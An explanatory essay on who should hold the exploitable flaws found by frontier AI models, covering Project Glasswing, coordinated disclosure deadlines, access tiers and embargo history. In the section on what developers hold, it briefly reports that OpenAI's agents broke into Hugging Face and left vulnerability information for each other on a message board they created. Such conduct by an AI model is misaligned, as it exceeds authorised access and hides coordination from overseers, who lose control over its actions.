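# Who should hold the exploitable knowledge that frontier AI models generate

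## What frontier models discover and why the first to know gains

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, discover things that nobody had noticed. Much of what they discover, such as a mathematical proof, does no harm when everyone knows it. Other findings are worth more the fewer people have them. For example, a model that reads an operating system's code may find a flaw that lets a stranger crash every machine running that system. Whoever learns of the flaw first can protect their own machines, attack other people's, or sell the finding to someone who will. Such a finding is privileged knowledge, meaning that someone can exploit it, few people know it, and it loses its value once others know it or act on it.

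Security researchers, software companies and intelligence agencies were arguing over who should hold exploitable knowledge long before AI models could produce it. Their customs developed when finding a serious flaw took rare skill and patience, so a second person was unlikely to find the same one soon. AI models find flaws in bulk, and the companies that build them have a large say in who learns of those flaws first because they choose who can use the models first.

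### One flaw from discovery to repair

In the weeks before 7 April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for being unusually hard to attack. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the programme through which it shared the model with selected organisations.

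A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system should forbid. This one was also a zero-day, a vulnerability that the product's maker does not know of or that has no fix. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. A vulnerability like this passes through six stages between the first suspicion and the last patched machine, and more people can know of it along the way.

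| Stage | What happens | Who can know |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A person or a model picks out a suspect piece of code | The finder, and anyone who found the same flaw earlier and kept quiet |
| Validation | The finder shows that the flaw is real, usually by triggering it | The same people, who now hold something close to an exploit |
| Report | The finder tells the maintainer, the person or group that looks after the software | Finder and maintainer |
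| Fix | The maintainer writes and tests a patch | Finder, maintainer, and those whom the maintainer brings in, such as companies that ship the software inside their own products |
| Public notice | The maintainer releases the patch and describes the flaw | Everyone who looks, attackers included |
| Installation | Operators update their machines | Everyone, while machines without the patch stay open to attack |

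Disclosure means passing the knowledge on. In coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells the software's maker privately, then tells the public once there is a fix or a deadline has passed. The agreed period of secrecy in between is called an embargo. The public notice usually comes with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies the flaw in a shared public list so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.

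The deadline is commonly 90 days, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities. Fixes often take longer. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software companies, the median time from report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. During those three or four months, an insider who runs the affected software can switch off the vulnerable feature or watch for attacks on it, while an outsider running the same software doesn't know to do either.

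Secrecy during an embargo relies on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime, which used to be a reasonable assumption. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, or roughly 1.4% over 90 days at a steady rate. But that estimate dates from when people and older tools did the searching, and parties who search the same code with similar models are likely to find the same flaws more often. In October 2026 three such parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large part of the web, within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the embargo had ended. One case does not establish a new rate, but it shows that attackers can exploit a flaw while those keeping the embargo are still silent about it.

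Public notice of a flaw starts a second race, between attackers writing exploits and users installing the patch. Anyone can compare the old code with the patched code and work back from the changed lines to the flaw. Mythos Preview wrote exploits for browser engines from public patches within hours. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), developed attacks against six releases of the Firefox browser using only what was public at the time of each release. Installation is far slower, and in large organisations a patch for software on users' machines can take more than six months to reach 90% of them.

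Recorded attacks have not sped up to match. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Among those listed within 90 days of their CVE record, Lbath and colleagues found that the median delay between record and listing was two to five days in every year since 2022, with no trend. They leave open whether this is because defenders have coped or because attackers do not yet use the models at scale or in ways that the catalogue captures.

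### Access to a model and access to its findings

Using a model is different from knowing what it has found, though debates about early access tend to conflate the two. The OpenBSD maintainers learned of the 27-year-old flaw in their code without access to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic reported it to them. A bank with access can scan its own systems and still not know about a flaw that another user of the model has already found in software the bank depends on. Contracts determine whether the developer and the other partners can see what one partner finds.

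A list of findings shrinks as patches go out, while access to a model lets its holder keep making new ones, including in software that belongs to others. Anthropic let organisations in its programme scan their own systems and also open-source systems, which their competitors and the general public rely on too. Restricting the model therefore limits who can make new findings but doesn't change who holds the existing ones. Releasing the model to everyone doesn't reveal the findings that early users have made and not yet reported.

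Outsiders can know that a finding exists without knowing what it is. For many flaws that still had no fix in April, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, which is a short string computed from the text. Nobody can practically recover a detailed report from its hash, but once the report is public, anyone can check that the two match, which shows that its author had it when the hash was published. The hashes settle who knew first, but they did not help anyone defend a machine.

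### How long a finding keeps its value

A software flaw keeps its value until a patch removes it. Until then, the holder can exploit it repeatedly against any number of targets, provided that no victim notices and works out what happened. One party, the maintainer, can fix the flaw for everyone who installs the update, so most proposals for handling flaws focus on how quickly and quietly the maintainer learns of them.

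Weaknesses in cryptography and communication protocols last longer, because thousands of products implement the same method and both ends of a connection have to change. RSA, a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into the two primes that multiply to make it. Challenge numbers of increasing size serve as public tests of that difficulty. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, an entry in a catalogue of notable primes, dates the previous record, an 829-bit number, to February 2020. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number, which offers only about as much protection as a 74-bit key in ordinary symmetric encryption, by the calculation in *New RSA number factored*. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to factor an 896-bit number, as Weis (2026) records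 in *RSA-896*. The computation ran on idle graphics processors, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

Both records came from faster engineering of a known method, not from new mathematics. The 2048-bit RSA keys in general use today remain far out of reach. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* estimates that they are some 35 billion times harder to factor than the September record. In November, however, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor old 1024-bit keys and cut the cost of forging signatures made with them, as Kovacs reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026).

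No single maintainer can issue a patch that fixes a device with an old key. Somebody has to replace the key and then everything that trusts it, some of which may be hardware that nobody can update. An eavesdropper who stored traffic encrypted under the old key may be able to read it years later, whatever the owner does now. The US timetable for retiring RSA in anticipation of quantum computers suggests how long replacement can take. Standards are to deprecate the method in 2030 and disallow it in 2035, and a secret shortcut against RSA would remain useful to its holder for most of that time. It is also less obvious whom a finder should tell. *Is RSA broken?* describes CIRG, a panel of 21 cryptographers formed to sort real breaks from false alarms. The panel has already assessed findings by Anthropic on lattice cryptography, the family of methods behind much of RSA's planned replacement.

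Market insights lose their value fastest, and they lose it through the holder's own trading. Suppose a model reads a company's filings alongside shipping records and infers that its sales have collapsed. A fund that believes the inference sells the shares, which pushes the price down, and each sale leaves a smaller gap between the price and the shares' true value to profit from. Once the price has adjusted, the insight is worth nothing, even if no one else ever learns how the fund came by it. There is no flaw for a maintainer to repair, and those who bought the shares from the fund bear the loss. What they are owed is a question for trading law rather than security practice.

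### Project Glasswing, April to October 2026

Models had been finding real vulnerabilities for some time before anyone restricted a model for that reason. In 2024 they mostly carried out single steps that people had laid out for them, though Google's Big Sleep agent reported zero-days that year. By August 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues, agents were finding and confirming flaws without human help about as accurately as an expert. The scale jumped with Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that it found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, across every major operating system and web browser. Someone then had to decide who would be told about these flaws and who would be allowed to look for more.

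Anthropic made that decision public on 7 April 2026, when it launched Project Glasswing. It named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Many of them had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in the announcement. It offered usage credits worth up to $100 million and pledged to donate $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It said it had no plans for a general release because the safeguards needed to block the most dangerous uses did not exist yet. It also suggested that an independent third-party body might eventually be the right home for such work.

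Anthropic first enlarged the project on 2 June, adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries and improving the representation of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that they were chosen because a successful attack on a member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The additions brought the total to about 200 groups, and Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check whether a competitor, supplier or trading counterparty was among them.

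One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded model of the same class, to the general public. It hands high-risk requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A sister model, Mythos 5, lifts those safeguards in some domains for trusted partners, according to the personal site mythos.one's summary of the company's statements. On 12 June a US export control directive barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone. A successor, Fable 5.1, was on general sale by 1 September. Mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes it and the restricted Mythos 5.1 as one model with two sets of safeguards, so the vetted organisations' advantage over everyone else by then was permission to use the restricted version.

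On 6 October Anthropic turned this arrangement into a standing system. Security professionals can apply for one of three access tiers in its Cyber Verification Program, and the members of Project Glasswing move to the Specialized Access tier.

### What models can find at the end of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the most demanding recent test on 1 December 2026. Its Zero Energy range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Unlike the institute's first ranges, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all of their completed runs, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

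The models started on a machine attached to the network, without any login, and were given only the goal of taking administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. Zorz reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some conditions made the test easier for the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, no person or AI was defending the network, one Windows protection for stored passwords was off, and a misconfigured router let the models reach inner services sooner than the designers intended. Even allowing generously for these advantages, $168 is a low price for work that includes original security research.

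Zero Energy was a company network built for the test, whereas Irregular, a company that evaluates models for security risks, tests them on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges in its FrontierCyber suite, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

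Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms assessed 1,752 findings by Mythos Preview and confirmed 90.6% of them, including some in code that experts and automated tools had examined for years. In October, 94.5% of the flaws that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro reported in one company's production code were real. These percentages don't measure how many flaws the models miss, so a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the software has no flaws. Systems available only to selected organisations write patches as accurately as experts, whereas publicly available systems write patches that mostly work but still need checking.

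The capability spreads within months. GLM 5.3 came out four months after partners first received Mythos Preview, and in Anthropic's own comparison it produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Across twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models trail closed ones by about eight months. The number of public vulnerability records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Under 3% of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, which is surely an undercount, since most records list no tool. It is not known how much of the rise is due to models.

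The scores that caused alarm in the spring have already been surpassed. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Eight months later, models were getting through a hardened network every time. A head start with any one model is therefore short, but each new model brings another head start and more findings that somebody will hold first.

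There are five main answers to who that should be:

- The developer and the partners it chooses should hold the findings, because they have the model, know what it can do and can start repairs before attackers catch up.
- The makers of the affected software should hold them, since nobody else can write the fix that ends the danger for all users.
- Governments should hold them, whether to decide case by case if a flaw is worth keeping for intelligence, police or military use, or to run a clearing house that checks reports and passes them on for repair.
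- A neutral custodian should hold them, one that neither uses the knowledge nor profits from it and that answers to more than one party.
- Nobody should hold them for long, because others will soon find the same flaws and secrecy mostly keeps the people at risk from protecting themselves.

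## The case for letting the developer choose who knows first

The developer of a frontier model learns what it can do before anyone else does. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities, but the ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). In the summer of 2026, OpenAI discovered during its own safety testing that its forthcoming model Astra had reached critical hacking abilities, and it delayed the release, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. At that point the company has to decide whom to tell, because hardly anyone outside it knows what the model can do.

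Developers base their case for choosing who knows first on how many flaws can be fixed before attackers find them. Anthropic warned that the rivals it expected to catch up within 6 to 12 months might release their models without safeguards. Attackers would then find the same flaws whatever Anthropic did, so it could influence only how many were fixed by then. OpenAI makes the same argument in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), which describes a narrowing "defender's window" for closing security gaps before attackers find them.

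Each additional person who knows of an unpatched flaw could leak it. If only a few organisations can be told during that time, each day of secrecy protects the most people when those organisations' patches reach the most machines. A patch to a browser or an operating system protects everyone who installs it, including people who have never heard of the programme that produced it. Anthropic described its partners' systems as a very large portion of the world's shared attack surface. The argument fits Microsoft or the Linux Foundation better than JPMorganChase, a bank that mostly defends its own systems and customers.

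### The Oracle's Gambit

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a game between an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first by committing to a window, the number of weeks during which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one. A window of zero means immediate release to both. The lab can also withhold the new model from both for the whole 48-week game.

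The defender and the attacker then race, each taking one action a week simultaneously. The defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, after which users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to detect the flaw and write an exploit, or can wait for the patch and work back from it. Shipping a tested patch always works, but every other attempt succeeds with a probability set by the player's AI model. Once the attacker has an exploit, it does damage every week in proportion to the share of machines without the patch, and the defender's loss equals the attacker's gain.

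Landolt and colleagues solve the race backwards from the last week to find each side's best play. They then pick the window with the highest payoff for the lab, which is

payoff = defender's welfare − (cost of delay per week × weeks withheld from the attacker).

The step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview shows how a head start for defenders helps. If a task has probability *p* of succeeding each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues estimate that an attacker using Mythos Preview has a weekly chance of 0.31 of detecting a flaw and 0.26 of writing an exploit, so an exploit takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The defender's weekly chances are 0.31 for detecting the flaw, 0.31 for patching it and 0.37 for testing the patch, which adds up to about 10.2 weeks with one more week for shipping. With the lower rates for Opus 4.6, the attacker takes 11.7 weeks and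 the defender 13.2. The defender's average lag therefore grows from about 1.5 weeks with Opus 4.6 to about 3.1 weeks with Mythos Preview.

| Lab's choice | Exploit ready | Patch shipped | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release to both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 7.6 |
| Head start for the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 3.1 |
| Withheld from both | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | 6.0 |

One unit of damage is a week of attacks when no machine has the patch. The damage figures are a rough calculation from the average times, assuming that 11% of machines install the patch each week and that the window lasts until the attacker has an exploit. They ignore luck and the possibility that the attacker could use the patch to work out an exploit.

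Immediate release saves the attacker 4.6 weeks and the defender only 3.0. Withholding the model leaves the attacker ahead. Only giving defenders a head start gets the patch out before the exploit is ready, and even then only about 17% of machines have installed it by that time. The head start more than halves the damage but doesn't prevent all of it.

In the full game with two vulnerabilities, the best window is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate release, it improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 units and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. The lab loses 1.2 units from the delay, at an assumed 0.05 units a week. Beyond 24 weeks, another week of secrecy protects too little to justify the added loss. With one vulnerability, the best window is typically about 12 weeks.

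### The assumptions behind the result

The result depends most on the attacker having fewer steps to complete. In a sensitivity test, the chances of successfully writing and testing a patch had the largest effect on the defender's welfare. If both steps always succeeded on the first attempt, a defender with Mythos Preview would ship a patch in 6.2 weeks on average, ahead of the attacker's 7.1 weeks, even under immediate release. Better automatic patching would therefore weaken the case for secrecy.

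The success rates are estimates rather than measurements. Landolt and colleagues had the model GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who read benchmark results and guessed the weekly chances of success. The researchers then redrew the rates 150 times for each of four model releases, within the range of the experts' disagreement, and a head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws. The result mostly holds despite disagreement within the panel, but five personas run on one model could easily share the same error.

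The game has no rival labs, so only the lab can close the gap. In reality, GLM 5.3 arrived after about 17 weeks. That is less than the recommended 24 weeks, but long enough for the one patch in the table to ship and start spreading.

The game also treats all defenders as one player, who gets the new model and patches everything. Real programmes leave most defenders out. A product whose maker has no early access goes through the other two options in turn, because its maker lacks the new model during the window and then gets it at the same time as everyone else. *The Oracle's Gambit* is therefore good support for giving a limited head start to people who can ship patches, but it gives no reason to think that a developer will pick the right people.

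Landolt and colleagues assume that the lab cares about the defender's welfare as much as the defender does. They acknowledge that a lab weighing its own costs may choose a shorter window than would be best for society. A lab that earns money from restricted access could be tempted to keep the window open too long.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI choose

Anthropic first chose organisations by the importance of their code. When it expanded Project Glasswing in June, it required each new member to meet its security standards before getting access. Many were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

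Partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their foundational systems. Anthropic expected them to search code for vulnerabilities, test compiled programs without seeing the source, secure individual devices and run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on their own systems.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme verifies applicants' identities and then loosens its models' safeguards for them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) contrasts this with access limited to a small, closed group and notes that OpenAI described expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

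OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how three levels of access worked in May. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published vulnerability and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for affected versions. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which a smaller group could use for authorised testing, built tools to attack the live target and used them to break into a local test service.

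In August OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers of its Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the system-level filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each option completed a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed them 1.5% of the time with ordinary access and 2.0% under Blue, so Blue made almost no difference for the most dangerous work. GPT-5.6-Cyber under Red completed them 95.0% of the time.

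Both companies also found a way to serve people they would not trust with the model itself. Since August, business customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, have been able to run Mythos 5 on code they own. They receive a list of findings, each with a category, a severity, a confidence rating and a suggested fix, but they cannot give Mythos 5 their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the main danger comes from direct access, where an attacker can try to steer the model towards harm. A tool that returns only a patch or a report gives the attacker much less to work with.

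OpenAI's partner programme follows the same principle. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) explains that security companies build its models into their products and keep the direct access, while their customers get the results. This spreads protection further than a list of 200 organisations can. It also adds another group of people who learn of flaws early, because a security company's staff see the flaws of every client they run the model for.

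By October Anthropic was also verifying applicants, under three tiers set out in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised attacks, for up to 75 approved users per organisation. Specialized Access covers high-risk tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users, and the US government helps review applicants for this tier.

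### Who could share what Glasswing partners found

Choosing who knows first leaves open whom those people may tell. Glasswing partners' agreements initially contained confidentiality terms. Findings went to Anthropic and stayed within the programme instead of being shared with other defenders, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

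An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the partners themselves had asked for the terms. They wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings, and they worried that attackers would target them (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). Both concerns are sensible for a company with a new list of its own unpatched flaws. But the same terms could stop a partner from warning others who ran the same software.

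Congressman Josh Gottheimer argued in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos should be able to tell smaller ones using similar software what it had found. The letter, reproduced in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), also asked OpenAI and other developers to allow this sharing.

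On 18 May Anthropic confirmed that it had changed its position. Partners could now share findings, tools, code and best practices with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media or the public. They still had to follow the norms of coordinated disclosure.

Gottheimer's office credited his letter with the change. But Quartz (2026) dates the letter to 18 May, and Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before. In Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings*, Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security Technology thought competition from OpenAI's Daybreak was the more believable cause.

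The revision let partners share findings but did not require it. Zhang pointed out that this left sharing to each partner's discretion, with no law or industry convention to guide the decision. She also doubted that anyone could tell which other organisations had the same vulnerabilities. US banks with access to Mythos did share findings with community and regional banks that lacked it, according to Quartz. The smaller banks still learned of the findings later, and only because a larger bank chose to tell them.

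### Objections to private selection

An applicant whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* offered an appeal form and said that the company expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake. The October rules drop the form and let Anthropic narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic does aim to decide on the lowest tier within two days, and organisations waiting for a higher tier can use a lower one if they qualify. But a company that loses access while a competitor keeps it still has no independent body to complain to.

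The developer's decision matters most to companies that sell security products, because it affects what they can offer. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Axios also noted that selective access lets the developers earn money from models they consider too dangerous to release freely. Three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, sell access to Anthropic's models through their clouds.

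The developers reply by subsidising defenders who could not pay. Besides its original usage credits and donations, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. OpenAI promised $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support over six months, with priority for water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks and similar groups. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the $1 billion is not cash and that OpenAI announced it on the day it released GPT-6 Astra. The offer could therefore help a small water utility cope with the new model's release, but it did not give the utility months to prepare beforehand.

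All eleven of Glasswing's named launch partners are headquartered in the United States. Anthropic can answer that their software runs worldwide and that the June expansion covered more than 15 countries. OpenAI has set up trusted-access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions including ENISA. But foreign partners can lose access for reasons unrelated to the developer's criteria. The export control directive of 12 June barred only foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone in response, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic later restored Mythos 5, with the government's approval, for a set of US organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

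Independent researchers did not get access to Mythos Preview and had to work with public models, so they could not test Anthropic's claims about it. This weakens the argument that the developer should choose because it knows the model best, since excluding other researchers helps preserve that advantage. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* makes a related point in favour of wider programmes, which let more organisations report results that others can reproduce.

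Anthropic now admits individual researchers, but only to Defense Access, which does not include exploit development. OpenAI accepts individuals as well as organisations in Daybreak Red. This helps lone researchers who need a working exploit to convince a maintainer that a flaw is serious, but it also requires OpenAI to trust more people with a model that completes 95% of advanced attack requests.

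These rules for outsiders don't cover what the developers hold. In August, OpenAI was investigating how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two employees said that the agents had created a message board where they left information about vulnerabilities, which helped them get in. That month, OpenAI also announced that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system that it did not name. Any of them could let an attacker gain greater control of a machine. OpenAI said it was working with partners and open-source developers to disclose and repair them. Until the patches arrive, everyone who runs that system depends on OpenAI to keep the list secure.

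## The case for leaving it to the makers of the affected software

The OpenBSD maintainers needed only a report to fix a 27-year-old flaw in their software. Supporters of coordinated disclosure argue that the people who can fix a flaw should always learn of it first and decide who else hears of it before the public does.

Only the maker can repair the flaw for every customer, and most other people who learn of it early add to the risk of a leak without helping to fix it. The maker also usually knows best which versions contain the flaw, which other products include the same code and how long a fix will take, so it can judge who needs time to prepare. The rule applies equally whether the finder is a student with a free model or a partner in Project Glasswing, and a maker can benefit without having been chosen for early access.

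Under this rule, an AI developer still chooses who can use its model but no longer decides who learns of the findings. It has to rely on makers, who have often been slow to act.

### Where the 90-day deadline came from

In the 1990s, researchers who reported flaws privately often got no answer. Some of them published the details on open mailing lists such as Bugtraq to shame the maker into a repair, which also informed attackers. The compromise was to report privately and set a date for publication. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University adopted a 45-day period in 2000. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in other companies' products and Google's own, and its 90-day deadline became the usual one.

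An attack mostly harms the maker's customers, while a repair takes the maker's engineers away from other work. As long as the flaw stays secret, the maker can postpone the repair with little harm to itself. A publication deadline makes delay embarrassing, and if the maker misses it, users at least learn that they need to protect themselves. Finders seldom have to publish a flaw that hasn't been fixed. By mid-2019, about 96% of the flaws that Project Zero had reported to makers were fixed before the team published them. The team has granted only five exceptions to its deadline in 12 years, according to Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

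The programming language PHP shows how long a repair can be delayed. An outside audit found a flaw in 2024, but nobody knew how to use it to run an attacker's code. PHP's security team works by consensus, and each possible fix risked breaking existing programs, opening a new way to crash servers or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. The few developers who understood the relevant code had many other duties. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. In 2026 researchers used AI to build such an attack, and a flaw that had seemed tolerable put a large part of the web at risk. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, called the delay "a structural failure".

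From 2021, Project Zero waited 30 days after a patch to publish the details, provided that the maker had met the 90-day deadline. On 13 November 2026 it switched to publishing a fixed number of days after its report to the maker, regardless of when the patch comes out (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The period is 90 days for now, and falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The table gives the publication day, counted from the report.

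| Maker releases the patch | Rule from 2021 | Rule now | From February 2027 | From January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 90 | Day 120 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

If a maker takes 47 days to release a patch, its users get 13 more days of secrecy under the present rule than under the old one. In 2028, the details would become public 17 days before the same maker released its patch.

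Silvanovich argued that the extra 30 days had become a false comfort, since attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Project Zero also finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with each maker over whether a fix counts. It refuses to allow more time for milder flaws because it argues that severity affects how much harm an attack does but not whether attackers find the flaw.

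Makers whom Project Zero consulted feared that an abrupt change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also warned that engineers would rush to fix flaws with a deadline before more serious flaws without one, and that some makers would give up on a deadline they could not meet. Phasing in the change gives makers time to get faster, but it does not help users when a more serious flaw waits because it was reported without a deadline.

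### How an embargo works

In the simplest embargo, only the finder and the maker know of the flaw until the maker releases a patch, and the finder publishes its own account on the agreed date. If attackers start using the flaw in the meantime, secrecy mainly keeps victims from defending themselves, so Project Zero and Anthropic both cut the deadline to seven days.

More organizations need advance notice of a flaw when it is in shared code. Most people who run Linux get it from a distribution such as Debian, Red Hat or Ubuntu, which packages the kernel with thousands of other programs. Many distributions ship older versions of the kernel that need an adapted patch. If the kernel's developers published a fix without warning, attackers could study it while users waited for their distribution to catch up. The distributors therefore have to join the embargo, although there are dozens of them and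 many compete with each other.

They do so through linux-distros, a private mailing list run by the security project Openwall. Under its long-standing rules, a distribution that wants to join must have users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of fixing security flaws promptly. A distribution that only rebuilds another's packages needs a special justification. Someone the community already knows must also vouch for the applicant.

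A flaw reported to the linux-distros list can stay private for at most 14 days, and the list's organisers prefer less than seven. The sender proposes a publication date, the distributions build and test their packages, and on that date the sender has to post the details to oss-security, a public list. The period can be this short because a fix should already exist. The kernel's developers ask finders not to write to linux-distros until the maintainers of the affected code have accepted a patch, since otherwise the 14 days could run out first. Dozens of distributors therefore hold the details for only days before publication, though a single maintainer may have held them for months.

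Members may use what they learn to prepare fixes for their users but, with rare exceptions, may not use it to protect their own servers early. This removes much of the private advantage of knowing first. Project Glasswing does not try to remove that advantage, and its partners joined partly to defend their own systems. Applicants for membership can also read the entry rules beforehand, whereas nobody outside Anthropic could have known in April which companies would qualify for Mythos Preview.

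### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

A mailing list with a 14-day limit could not have handled Meltdown and Spectre, which are flaws in modern processors. These processors guess which instructions will come next and carry them out early, leaving traces that a malicious program can use to work out other programs' secrets, such as passwords. On 1 June 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the problem to the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm. Nobody could recall the chips already in use, so the makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services had to work around the flaws in software. Project Zero granted a rare exception to its disclosure deadline, and the parties agreed to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018.

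The embargo ended on 3 January, after 216 days. Developers had been rushing an unusually large change into the public Linux code, outsiders guessed that it addressed a serious flaw, and The Register reported the story on 2 January. Several other teams, including one at Graz University of Technology, had independently found the flaws. Well before AI models could find such flaws, visible repair work and rediscovery already threatened long embargoes.

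The Wall Street Journal then reported that Intel had told a small group of customers about the flaws, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government. The Department of Homeland Security learned of them from the news. No public evidence shows that anyone in China misused the information, but critics pointed out that the Chinese government could have known before the US government did.

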